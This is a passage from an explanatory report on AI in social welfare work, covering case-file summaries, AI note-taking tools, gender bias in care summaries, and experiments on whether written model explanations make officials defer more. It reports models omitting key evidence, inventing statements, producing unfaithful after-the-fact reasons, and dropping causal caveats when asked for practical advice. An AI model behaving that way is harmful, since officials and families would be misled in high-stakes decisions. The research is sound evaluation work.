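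> Leo's mother started an evening job last month, and his grandmother minded the children until she went into hospital two weeks ago. Since then Leo has come to school hungry three times and says he was alone at home on two evenings. His mother has asked the school for a free breakfast place. Investigators who visited twice in 2023 found food in the kitchen and no neglect.

Every sentence in both summaries is true. An official who read the first would probably open an investigation, and one who read the second might look for an evening childminder and close the referral.

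The search had already skewed the first summary before the model began writing. Someone at the agency, or at the firm that sold the software, had chosen a query about neglect and a limit of five passages. The entry about the grandmother's illness scored lowest because nothing in it sounds like neglect, yet her illness may be the reason Leo was alone. The model then made its own selection, leaving out the result of the 2023 investigation even though its input included it.

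The order of the facts also affects how they are read. The hunger looks like the latest episode in a series in the first summary, where it comes before a history of trouble, and like a childcare problem in the second, where it follows the grandmother's illness. The file doesn't establish either reading, and the phrase "since then" suggests a cause that nobody has checked. Wording can change the impression too. The mother "attends one of three voluntary" appointments in the file but "missed two of three" in the summary. The counts match, but without the word "voluntary" she seems to have failed to do something required.

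The choice of format can settle some of this in advance. Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Social Service with AI*, built a prototype on GPT-4 Turbo with 27 practitioners from two agencies in a Southeast Asian country, then tried it with 24 more. Users pasted in their rough notes and asked for either an assessment of the client's risks, strengths or challenges, or a report under five headings, one of which was "protective factors". A worker who picks "risks" for Leo's family will get a page of risks, and a colleague who later reads that page in the file may not know that the worker could have asked for strengths.

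### A missing page in a barring referral

Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. It makes decisions about workers rather than families, but its caseworkers read the same kind of material as child-protection staff. In its referral guide, the DBS asks employers for minutes of disciplinary hearings, witness statements, dismissal letters, social-care records and details of any police involvement.

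Since 2026 the caseworkers have also had an AI-generated summary. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the transparency record that the DBS published in mid-October for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. When a caseworker first opens a referral from the online portal, the tool attaches a PDF of key points, each with a citation to its source document. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the text, Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 handles the search, and a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model captions images. Caseworkers use the summary at triage, the first look at a case. According to the record, they still review the evidence and make every decision themselves.

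The DBS lists invention and omission among the tool's risks. Besides the citations, two automated checks are meant to catch errors. One tests whether each statement follows from the evidence, and the other tests whether the text stays within the passages the search returned. Illingworth points out that neither tests whether the search returned the right passages. The first summary of Leo's file would pass both checks, and each of its citations would lead to a real document.

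Illingworth worries most about referrals that stop at triage because the summary omitted the alarming page. The opposite error is just as possible if the summary omits a witness statement that clears a teaching assistant. The teaching assistant would at least get a chance to object, whereas nobody writes to the children when a referral closes too early. The DBS writes to anyone it is minded to bar, discloses the information it is relying on and allows eight weeks for a reply.

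The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of at most 60 pages each, then on about 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure. Even a perfect result on the real cases would have left considerable doubt, because a tool that dropped something vital from 1 case in 100 would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of making no such error in 140 cases (0.99 to the power of 140 is 0.24). At 1,200 referrals a month, that error rate would produce about 12 defective summaries a month.

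The protection against such errors is the rule that caseworkers must review the source material. About 16 caseworkers share the 1,200 monthly referrals, so each handles about 75 a month, or three or four a day. If triage were their only work, they would have around two hours per case. They may well have time to read the documents, so Illingworth's complaint that the DBS has decided these files are not worth a person's reading time goes further than the evidence. Whether they read the documents as closely once they have a summary is harder to know, and one way to find out would be to plant known omissions in the summaries.

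### Sentences that nobody said

Note-writing tools work at an earlier stage. They transcribe a social worker's conversation with a client and turn it into a case note, so they help create the file that other tools will summarise. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* gives Microsoft Copilot and Magic Notes as commercial examples. According to CARE (2026), a campaign group, 85 local authorities now use transcription tools in social care, a figure from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Ministers want wider use of the technology, and in November the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announced guidance to help more care services adopt AI.

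The tools are attractive because they could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, as Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* for the Ada Lovelace Institute. But the institute's research also found false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. A tool could make this kind of error if Leo's mother said that she was "dead on her feet" after a late shift and it wrote that she had expressed thoughts of death.

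The research can't show how common such errors are. It is based on 39 interviews with social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Interviews can establish that a fault occurs and what people think of it, but measuring how often it occurs would require comparing a sample of notes with the recordings. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that the worker who signs off a bad note may face professional or legal consequences.

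An invented sentence is most dangerous once it is in the file. If a second model later summarises Leo's records, it can quote the invented note about his mother's thoughts of death accurately and cite it correctly. The automated checks would pass the summary because they compare it with the file, not with what his mother said.

People who were present can catch these errors. One worker in the study by Tan and colleagues noticed that the prototype had misinterpreted a client's nickname and planned to correct the text after pasting it in. Other workers were content to copy the output unchanged. An official who has never met the client cannot tell that a nickname is wrong.

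The clearest failure rate for official summaries comes from asylum work, where the Home Office uses a model to condense interview transcripts for the civil servants who decide claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. That is 22%, with a margin of about six points either way. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so a failed summary might contain an invented arrest or only lack a reference. The tool reportedly runs on GPT-4o, which is an old model, and asylum interviews are not benefit claims. The figure is still relevant to welfare, because condensing a long personal account is much the same task in both.

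Claimants can't easily catch the errors. They may correct the interview record, but the Open Rights Group says that nobody tells them about the AI and that they can't see or correct the summary.

### The same needs, written up for a man and for a woman

A summary can also emphasise or downplay a fact without inventing or omitting anything. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias*, tested whether this depends on a person's sex. Several models summarised male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. The two versions of each record differed only in sex, so any consistent difference between the summaries came from the model.

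*Gender bias in large language models (LLMs) in adult social care* (Rickman, 2024) reports that Google's Gemma played down women's physical and mental health needs, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no sign of bias. According to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*, Gemma used the words "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and more often omitted similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* gives an example in which the same notes led to a man of 84 being described as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", and a woman as "independent" despite her limitations.

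Both descriptions could fit the notes, because someone with poor mobility may still manage alone. An official who checked either summary against the file might find nothing to correct. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares many pairs of summaries, which caseworkers don't do.

The study measured wording, not the care people received. A social worker who knows the woman may disregard the word "independent". But care depends on assessed need, so a report that understates her need could lead to her getting fewer hours of help. Both models date from 2024, and Google has since released newer versions of Gemma. The difference between the models is probably the more lasting finding, since it means an agency can't assume one model is fair because another was. Rickman's method would also work for ethnicity, though a new name may clash with details in the file about language, religion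 or family, while swapping "he" for "she" leaves most of the file intact.

### Tracking a family's goals in Canada

The Canadian agency wanted help judging from case notes whether families were making progress, a narrower task than writing a summary. It suspected that it was staying involved with some families for too long. Each family has a service plan with specific activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 one note and one activity at a time. They asked it to summarise the note and then say, yes or no, whether the summary showed work towards the activity.

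The researchers used the version with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the records never left their control. One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 families and answered the same question by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about unclear cases.

| Length of the case | Cohen's kappa | Unrelated notes wrongly marked "yes" | Related notes missed |
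|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model and the researcher agreed on 80% of notes in the shortest cases. Two readers answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 50%, so the actual agreement was about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In cases lasting 233 to 387 days, it was only 40% of the way.

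Most of the errors were false positives. Suppose 50 of 100 notes from one of those longer cases concern the activity. The model would correctly answer "yes" for about 43 of them and wrongly answer "yes" for about 24 of the other 50, so more than a third of its "yes" answers would be false. A manager looking at the results would see a family making steady progress in notes that were about something else.

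Some of the causes look fixable. The model treated any mention of safety or support as work on a "safety plan" or a "support system", terms with a particular meaning in child welfare. It missed a note about a mother's hospital stay because it did not connect the hospital's initials or the term "Form 1" with mental health. The researchers had also removed names to protect the families, so the model attributed one parent's actions to another. A newer model with access to the names would probably avoid many of these errors.

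Other causes would make the notes hard for any reader to interpret. In the longest cases, new problems made the plan outdated. For example, a parent who is supposed to work on communicating with a child might be put under house arrest and be unable to visit. The notes then stop mentioning the goal because it no longer applies, so the agency can learn little about how the family is doing by counting mentions.

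In another case, the plan called for the agency to find a mediator for the separated parents, but they fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating. The practitioners on the research team thought that managers might not count this as progress, because mediation was not the caseworker's job, but that front-line staff might. The model's output has to be yes or no, and someone who reads a "yes" will not learn that managers and front-line staff might disagree about it.

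### How a language model arrives at 14%

The tools in Colorado and Pennsylvania use a fixed formula, so the same records always give the same score. A language model asked for Leo's chance of removal has no such formula. It gives every possible next piece of text a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one piece:

chance of choosing piece i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of piece i, the sum runs over all the candidates, and T is a setting called the temperature. Many current models write out some reasoning before the final number, which changes the scores, but they choose the number in the same way.

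Suppose that the model has only two possible answers for Leo, "10%" with a score of 2.0 and "20%" with a score of 1.8. At a temperature of 1, it produces "10%" about 55 times in 100 and "20%" about 45 times. At a temperature of 0.1, it produces "10%" about 88 times in 100. The 55 and the 88 measure how often the model produces "10%", not Leo's chance of removal.

Lowering the temperature is a sensible way to get consistent labels, and the Canadian researchers used 0.1 when they had Llama sort notes by theme. But it can make a risk estimate misleading. An official who asks three times and gets "10%" each time will naturally take the answer as settled, even though the model gave "20%" almost as high a probability.

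A model's probabilities are well calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. Of 100 children to whom a model gives a 14% chance of removal, about 14 should later be removed. There is little evidence on how well calibrated language models are in welfare work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) cites general experiments from 2022, in which Kadavath and colleagues found that models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy to some extent but was too high on hard questions. Those models are long out of date, and confidence in an answer to a factual question differs from a forecast about a family.

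An agency could test calibration on its own closed cases by asking the model for a number on each, grouping cases with similar numbers, and comparing the numbers with what happened. It would have to leave out everything written after the decision date. Otherwise the model might read about the removal in a later note and report it instead of predicting it.

### One violent parent, four models

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how repeatable such numbers are. The researchers wrote one divorce case under Czech law and asked four models what share of the children's time each parent should have. They then added a problem, such as heavy drinking or violence, to one parent at a time, and gave each version to each model 20 times. The parents were called Adam and Eve in half the versions and Parent1 and Parent2 in the rest.

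The table shows the average percentage of time the models gave to a parent who had repeatedly hurt the other parent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Adam | Parent1 (Adam unnamed) | Eve | Parent2 (Eve unnamed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 2 (7) | 15 (26) | 22 (34) | 5 (13) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27 (4) | 29 (2) | 68 (5) | 30 (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 (4) | 23 (6) | 24 (4) | 23 (7) |
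| Llama 3.3 | 35 (10) | 34 (10) | 41 (5) | 40 (2) |

The answers varied greatly between models. One gave a violent father 2% of the children's time and another gave the same father 35%, so an agency that changed supplier could get different answers even if its policy stayed the same.

Repeated runs of one model could also give very different answers. When Eve had harmed the children themselves, GPT-5 nano gave her an average of 5.5% of the time with them, with a standard deviation of 22.35. Eighteen answers of 0, one of 10 and one of 100 would produce those figures. If that is what happened, an official who asked once would usually be told that she should have no time with the children, but occasionally that she should have all of it.

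Llama 3.3 was much more consistent on some questions. When a parent had depression, it split the time equally in every usable run. That consistency has some value, but it doesn't show that the answer is good.

The 68% from Claude Haiku 4.5 is the strangest result. Harašta and colleagues read it as part of a pattern in which mothers get more time than fathers with the same problem. Eve also earned less than Adam and had taken parental leave, so the two are not quite comparable, but Parent2 had the same history as Eve and got 30%. The model may instead have written some ratios with the mother's share first and others with the father's, in which case a 30 could end up in the data as a 70. The same model gave Eve 67% when she had harmed the children and the unnamed mother 3%, which looks more like an error in the order of the shares than a preference. If an office acted on the number, a reversed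 ratio would do as much harm as a bias, but it would be much easier to fix.

All these results come from one invented case, and Harašta and colleagues describe them as preliminary and ran no significance tests. The models were mostly small, fast ones from 2025, and today's best models might give more consistent answers. The experiment can't measure calibration because there is no true share to compare the answers with. About 13% of the 2,880 runs returned no usable ratio.

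### Reasons that arrive after the number

Officials who see only a score make up their own reasons for it, as the Douglas County teams did. A language model can give reasons along with the score. For Leo, it might produce "14%, mainly because his sister has been in foster care".

In that answer the number comes first, so the model writes the reason as a plausible continuation of a text that already contains the 14%. The reason may match what drove the number, but the process doesn't guarantee it. Asking for reasons first is better, because the model then generates the number from a text that includes them. The number can still depend on details that the reasons leave out. In the Czech experiment, some averages changed when the parents were given names, and a written justification would be unlikely to cite a mother's name as a reason.

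A simple way to check whether the sister's stay in foster care was the main reason for the language model's answer is to remove it from the file and ask again. Removing it lowered the estimate from 14% to about 4% in the invented regression behind Leo's original score. If the language model still answers "14%", the stay was not the main reason, even if it sounded sensible.

The reasons a model gives can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Okumura gave four 2026 models a correlation from a business setting that was too weak to establish a cause, and varied the request. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, they warned in 92–100% of answers that the data did not show a cause. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in only 7–18%. Of the 200 practical answers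 that had to give a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one included the warning.

When Okumura followed up with a short request to reconsider the causal relationships, the models gave the warning in 71–100% of cases, so they could recognise the problem. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, and the rates may not carry over to welfare, but the same problem exists there. Families on income support may appear more often among removals. A model asked what can be concluded from a file might point out that poverty, closer monitoring or something else could explain this, while a model asked to justify investigating Leo's mother might list her income support as a risk without that warning.

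Agencies have a reason to word their requests to a language model as carefully as they would word a form for staff. A model asked "What does the file show, and what does it leave open?" is likely to write a different report than it would if asked "Why should we investigate?" about the same records.

### What is lost from the notes and from the score

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* reviews several studies that compare what caseworkers write with what risk tools use, including work by Saxena and colleagues. They analysed case notes by topic and found patterns of work that other research methods had missed, as well as signs of how procedures and temporary circumstances shape decisions. A risk score leaves out details of this sort, such as a caseworker ending up mediating between two parents, because the database has no column for them.

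A score can also include a judgement without showing it. Saxena and colleagues found child-welfare tools that used a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. In Leo's case, the missed appointments would raise such a score by an amount that nobody sees. Someone reading the notes could find out that the appointments were voluntary and ask whether they clashed with work.

Case notes have gaps too. Caseworkers write them partly to defend their decisions later, and the family's view usually appears only as the worker recorded it. Notes also seem to be a limited basis for forecasting. The same review cites Moon and colleagues, who had problems when they tested whether case notes could predict future outcomes. A fluent report based on the notes may therefore explain well how a family reached this point but be a poor guide to what will happen next.

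The main disadvantage of reports is that they make cases harder to compare than scores do. A supervisor can sort 40 referrals by score in a second, but has to decide what to look for before sorting 40 pages of prose.

Errors are also harder to count in a report. Grimon and Mills could describe their tool's accuracy with one statistic and then check the scores against hospital records. To evaluate 1,000 reports, people have to read them alongside the files and agree on which omissions matter, and the Canadian team had to discuss even some yes-or-no answers before agreeing. This difficulty probably helps explain why risk scores come with published error rates and the barring summaries do not. The lack of published error rates does not mean the summaries are worse.

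### What developers ask of agencies

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars automated decisions without human supervision if they materially harm people's rights, and gives social welfare as an example.

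Both policies would forbid a system that stops someone's benefit based on a model's answer that no official has looked at. Their requirements for what the official must do are much looser. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary before approving a claim's rejection has arguably met the requirement for human review, even if the summary left out the page that mattered.

The policies also depend on the developer having some control over the service. The DBS runs GPT OSS 120B on Amazon's platform, and OpenAI released that model under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. As Illingworth notes, OpenAI does not receive the referrals. That helps confidentiality, but OpenAI also cannot see how caseworkers use the summaries, including whether they have stopped opening the files.

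## Whether written reasons make people defer more than numbers do

Officials who have to review a model's output may find written reasons useful because they can check them, or may simply find them convincing. In most experiments so far, reasons have made people follow a model more often without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The clearest exception is a verbal reasoning test in which readers could check each reason against the text it was about.

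Most of these experiments compared a model's answer alone with the same answer plus text, and most participants were students or members of the public. None gave some welfare officials a report on a family and others a score for the same family. The findings about adding text to an answer are therefore firmer than the findings about text versus numbers.

### An answer alone or an answer with reasons

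Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues recruited 320 people online for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Half of them predicted whether school students would pass a course, and half predicted whether adults earned more than $108,000 a year. For each of 20 cases, they saw a table of facts about the person and an answer from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation for the answer. The rest saw one that was neutral, persuasive, or written in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style" (the prompt's wording).

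The neutral explanation had the clearest effect. People followed GPT-4o more often with it than with the answer alone (t = 2.83, p = 0.03 after a correction for multiple comparisons). The persuasive version produced a smaller increase that could be chance (t = 2.34, p just under 0.09), and the rate seemed to fall back with the propaganda version. The paper shows the rates only in a chart, but the test statistics imply that the neutral text raised them by about 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Because people were randomly assigned to the versions, the increase is evidence that even a plainly written explanation can produce deference.

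Accuracy did not detectably change (p = 0.44). GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so following it more often should have helped, but much of the extra following occurred when it was wrong. People who saw only the answer followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. The explanations seem to have weakened that sense. Marusich and colleagues did not plan this last analysis in advance, so it is less certain than the rest.

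One of the neutral explanations suggests how this could happen. It concerned a manager who worked only 28 hours a week, a reason to doubt that she had a high income. GPT-4o had already answered "yes", as its prompt required, and then explained away the short hours by noting that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. Someone with only the table might have given the 28 hours more weight. A welfare agency therefore can't make a report safe just by asking for neutral language, because an explanation with neutral wording can still favor one answer.

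In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found that written reasons raised people's accuracy by about three percentage points. The 240 participants, who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether asking prices were reasonable. They were advised by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which gave correct advice on 75% of the cars. With written reasons, people followed 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9%. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without reasons, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy therefore rose because people followed the advice more and the model was better at the task than they were, with no clear sign that the reasons helped them catch errors. When people overrode the advice, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

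Extra deference may help a child-protection screener less than it helps an amateur guessing the price of a car, because a screener who has just spoken to the school nurse is in a much stronger position to judge the case.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two further assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its technical details. When the two agreed, people who could see them followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, so the agreement was no reason for confidence. Both assessments also came from the same model. A welfare report could give the same false reassurance by saying that the case notes and the benefit records "both indicate" neglect when a caseworker had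 copied one from the other.

### Written explanations against probabilities

Neither of those experiments tested numerical output. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations with probabilities in two experiments with university students. One used visual puzzles, in which the solver works out the rules behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight options. The other used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which ask the reader to analyse a short argument. Each student answered ten hard questions with a model's answer on the screen, and the model was right on six of them.

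The table shows how often students accepted a right answer, how often they still reached the right answer after seeing a wrong one (error recovery), and how many questions they got right overall. Each row describes 20 students.

| Task and output | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
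| Verbal reasoning: answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal reasoning: answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal reasoning: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Verbal reasoning: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the visual puzzles, students recovered from 30 of 80 errors with probabilities and 13 of 80 with explanations. Each group had only 20 students, with four wrong answers each. A test across all the groups with AI help fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and accuracy was similar in all of them. The two groups also saw output from different models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, supplied the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles separately for each model, so one group may have faced more tempting mistakes.

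An earlier experiment by the same team, with 27 students, measured the effects of a model's answer and its explanation separately. Students solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing the model's answer. They then saw an explanation, either as text or as a picture highlighting parts of the puzzle. Their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Reading the reasons for a decision might similarly make officials more confident in it without making them more accurate.

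On verbal reasoning questions, students who read ChatGPT-5's written explanations got 72.5% right, more than any other group and more than ChatGPT-5's own 60%. The advantage in accuracy is clear (p < 0.001), but the advantage in error recovery is less so. Students with explanations corrected 38 of the model's 80 errors, compared with 28 for students shown probabilities, and by a rough calculation chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. Even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

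Software can act on probabilities more readily than on text. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a rule that accepted DCNet's answer whenever its highest probability exceeded the second highest by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. In a welfare agency, such a rule would automate some decisions that caseworkers would otherwise make with the algorithm's help.

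### What the reader can check

The most likely reason for the reversal is that explanations were easier to check for the verbal arguments than for the visual puzzles. If ChatGPT-5 writes that an answer contradicts the second sentence of the argument, a student can reread that sentence. An explanation of a visual puzzle might refer to a shape that rotates from one panel to the next, which the student has to picture before comparing it with the grid. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this extra work made the explanations less useful. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers gave it the counts.

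Checkability also helps explain the experiments on incomes and used cars, where people could check the facts in an explanation but not its conclusion. For example, a table can show that a student missed only two classes, but not whether the student passed. Mishra and colleagues make a similar argument, drawing on Fok and Weld's proposal that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify the answer.

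That can't be the full explanation, because the expert explanations in the verbal test were also text on the screen, and they helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. This may be because ChatGPT-5 had to write a sentence or two about how every answer option related to the argument, so students could read about the options it had rejected and might notice that one sounded better. The probabilities in this test were also poor. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, whereas DCNet tended to spread its probabilities over several options. Readers can use a probability to spot likely errors only if it is lower when the model is likely to be wrong. The experiments can't show how much the task, the model and the type of explanation each contributed, because all three changed at once.

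For a welfare agency, whether an official is checking a fact or a conclusion matters more than whether it is presented in words or pictures. An official can confirm in a minute or two that Leo's sister spent four months in foster care, but no document can confirm that Leo is likely to enter care himself. If a report contains both statements, the official may trust the prediction more than is justified because the fact about his sister is accurate.

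Welfare decisions vary in this respect. An officer deciding whether a payment counts as income under a written rule is in much the same position as a student answering an LSAT question, because the rule and the bank statement are both available and a good explanation would connect them. A screener assessing the danger to a child is more like the people predicting incomes, however well the report cites its sources. The verbal-reasoning result therefore supports some optimism about explanations of eligibility decisions, but not about explanations of risk.

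### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

If people defer to a model's conclusion, one remedy is to leave it out. Miller (2023) proposes this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and illustrates it with two imaginary friends: Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then justifies it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision software to behave more like Prudence and let the user choose which options to examine.

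Software can produce such evidence by giving each fact a weight. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used this formula:

weight of a fact for an option = log (chance of the fact if the option is true / chance of the fact if it is false)

A positive weight supports the option and a negative weight opposes it. Suppose 30% of the children an agency later removes have a sibling who has been in foster care, compared with 6% of other children. The ratio is 5 and the weight, which is its natural logarithm, is 1.6, so the sister's stay in foster care is evidence that Leo will be removed. Suppose also that 10% of removed children have had an investigation that found no neglect, compared with 20% of others. The ratio is 0.5 and the weight is −0.7, which is evidence against removal.

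The model used by Le and colleagues adds up the weights, which makes sense only if the facts are independent. In Leo's file, his mother's time in hospital in 2020 and his sister's stay in foster care were part of the same episode. A list that gave each its full weight would count that episode twice, and a reader would see it as two pieces of evidence.

Le and colleagues gave 302 people six facts about each of 12 houses and asked them to judge whether each house's price was low, medium or high. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

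| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, no answer | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. People who saw evidence on all three prices did slightly but significantly better than the other two groups, and took no longer. Showing only the evidence on the answer and hiding the answer itself worked badly, apparently because people could not tell what the evidence supported and relied on their own impressions of the house.

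The model still influenced people when they did not see its recommendation. They agreed with more than half of its wrong recommendations, because the evidence they saw came from the same model. For one house, the evidence pointed so firmly to a medium price that everyone who saw it chose "medium", although the true price was high.

The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing the answer, showing evidence on every option led people to agree with about 21 fewer in 100 wrong answers and about 7 fewer in 100 right ones. If these rates held, the losses would outweigh the gains once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because some people who avoided the model's wrong answer will have picked another wrong one.

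A second test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no benefit. It gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals and asked for the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate answers. The evidence consisted of bar charts and a text that GPT-4o wrote from them.

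| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 0.200 | 41 |
| A probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| A probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row is the closest to Miller's proposal and has the worst score, but none of the differences in accuracy were significant (p = 0.154). The second and third rows are the closest any of the experiments comes to a direct comparison of a number with a text. People took about 15 seconds longer per decision with the text, with no detectable improvement. Kornowicz did not measure how often people deferred to either.

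Afterwards, participants described how they had decided. People without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, compared with 2.0 for those who saw a probability and 1.7 for those who saw the evidence on screen. Kornowicz suspects that people were leaving some of the thinking to the software, and if so, the written evidence did not prevent it. But the AI groups may have mentioned fewer facts because they also had the AI to write about.

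The two experiments differed in many ways, including the number of facts and whether people had to click to see the evidence, but the difference in the models' accuracy may matter more. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the experiment, or 75%. At that accuracy, the rough calculation from the house prices predicts little or no gain from hiding the answer. Le and colleagues may have found a benefit largely because their model was wrong so often.

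Another problem was that only 62.6% of the people with buttons opened the evidence in every round, although they had just four decisions to make and money at stake. Miller had warned that people might ignore the evidence, and recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions when people have time to explore the options. Douglas County's teams don't have that time, though Britain's barring caseworkers might.

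### A chatbot that explained the rules

One trial did involve people who work with benefit claimants. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot for caseworkers improved their accuracy "by an average of 40%". The chatbot answered questions about policy and did not assess people, so the result is not strong support for written output in welfare work.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in full. The 125 caseworkers worked for non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, where they helped people apply for benefits but did not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of the food-stamp programme. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which only older or disabled clients can do. Two specialists had confirmed the right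 answer to every question, which nobody could do for a judgement such as whether a mother is coping.

Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70.4%, a gain of 21 percentage points, or a little over 40% of the starting figure. The researchers simulated the chatbot by writing its suggestions in advance, and they varied the share that were right from 53% to 100%. More than half of the caseworkers with suggestions saw a version that was at least 96% right. The real chatbot, built by a company called Nava, got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right. Caseworkers gained 24 points with simulated chatbots of about that quality (80–93%), so the 21-point average gives a fair idea of the size of the benefit.

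On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time when they saw no suggestion and only 18.5% of the time when they saw a wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right. They also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was, since the correlation between its real accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04. But they didn't always follow its suggestions, because they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was right.

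These results are compatible with the idea that people catch errors when they can check the answer. Benefit rules are among the easiest things to check in welfare, but the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. The caseworkers saw a confident answer without the rule behind it, so they could check it only against their memories. According to Nava's *Assistive Chatbot* page, the real tool quotes its sources directly so that caseworkers can verify the answers. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether such quotations improve accuracy.

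The trial is a reasonable guide to what might happen if benefit officers used a chatbot to look up unfamiliar rules, although officers who specialise in one programme would have less to gain. It is of little use for predicting how people would respond to a report on whether a family is neglecting a child. The harm from wrong text is the finding most likely to carry over, because wrong text misled experienced caseworkers, who averaged four years in the job, even on questions they found easy.

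The trial also can't show whether people would keep using such a tool. In a separate 14-week pilot that Nava ran in Los Angeles, use tended to decline unless the organisation kept encouraging it, according to Digital Government Hub.

### Trained officials and long files

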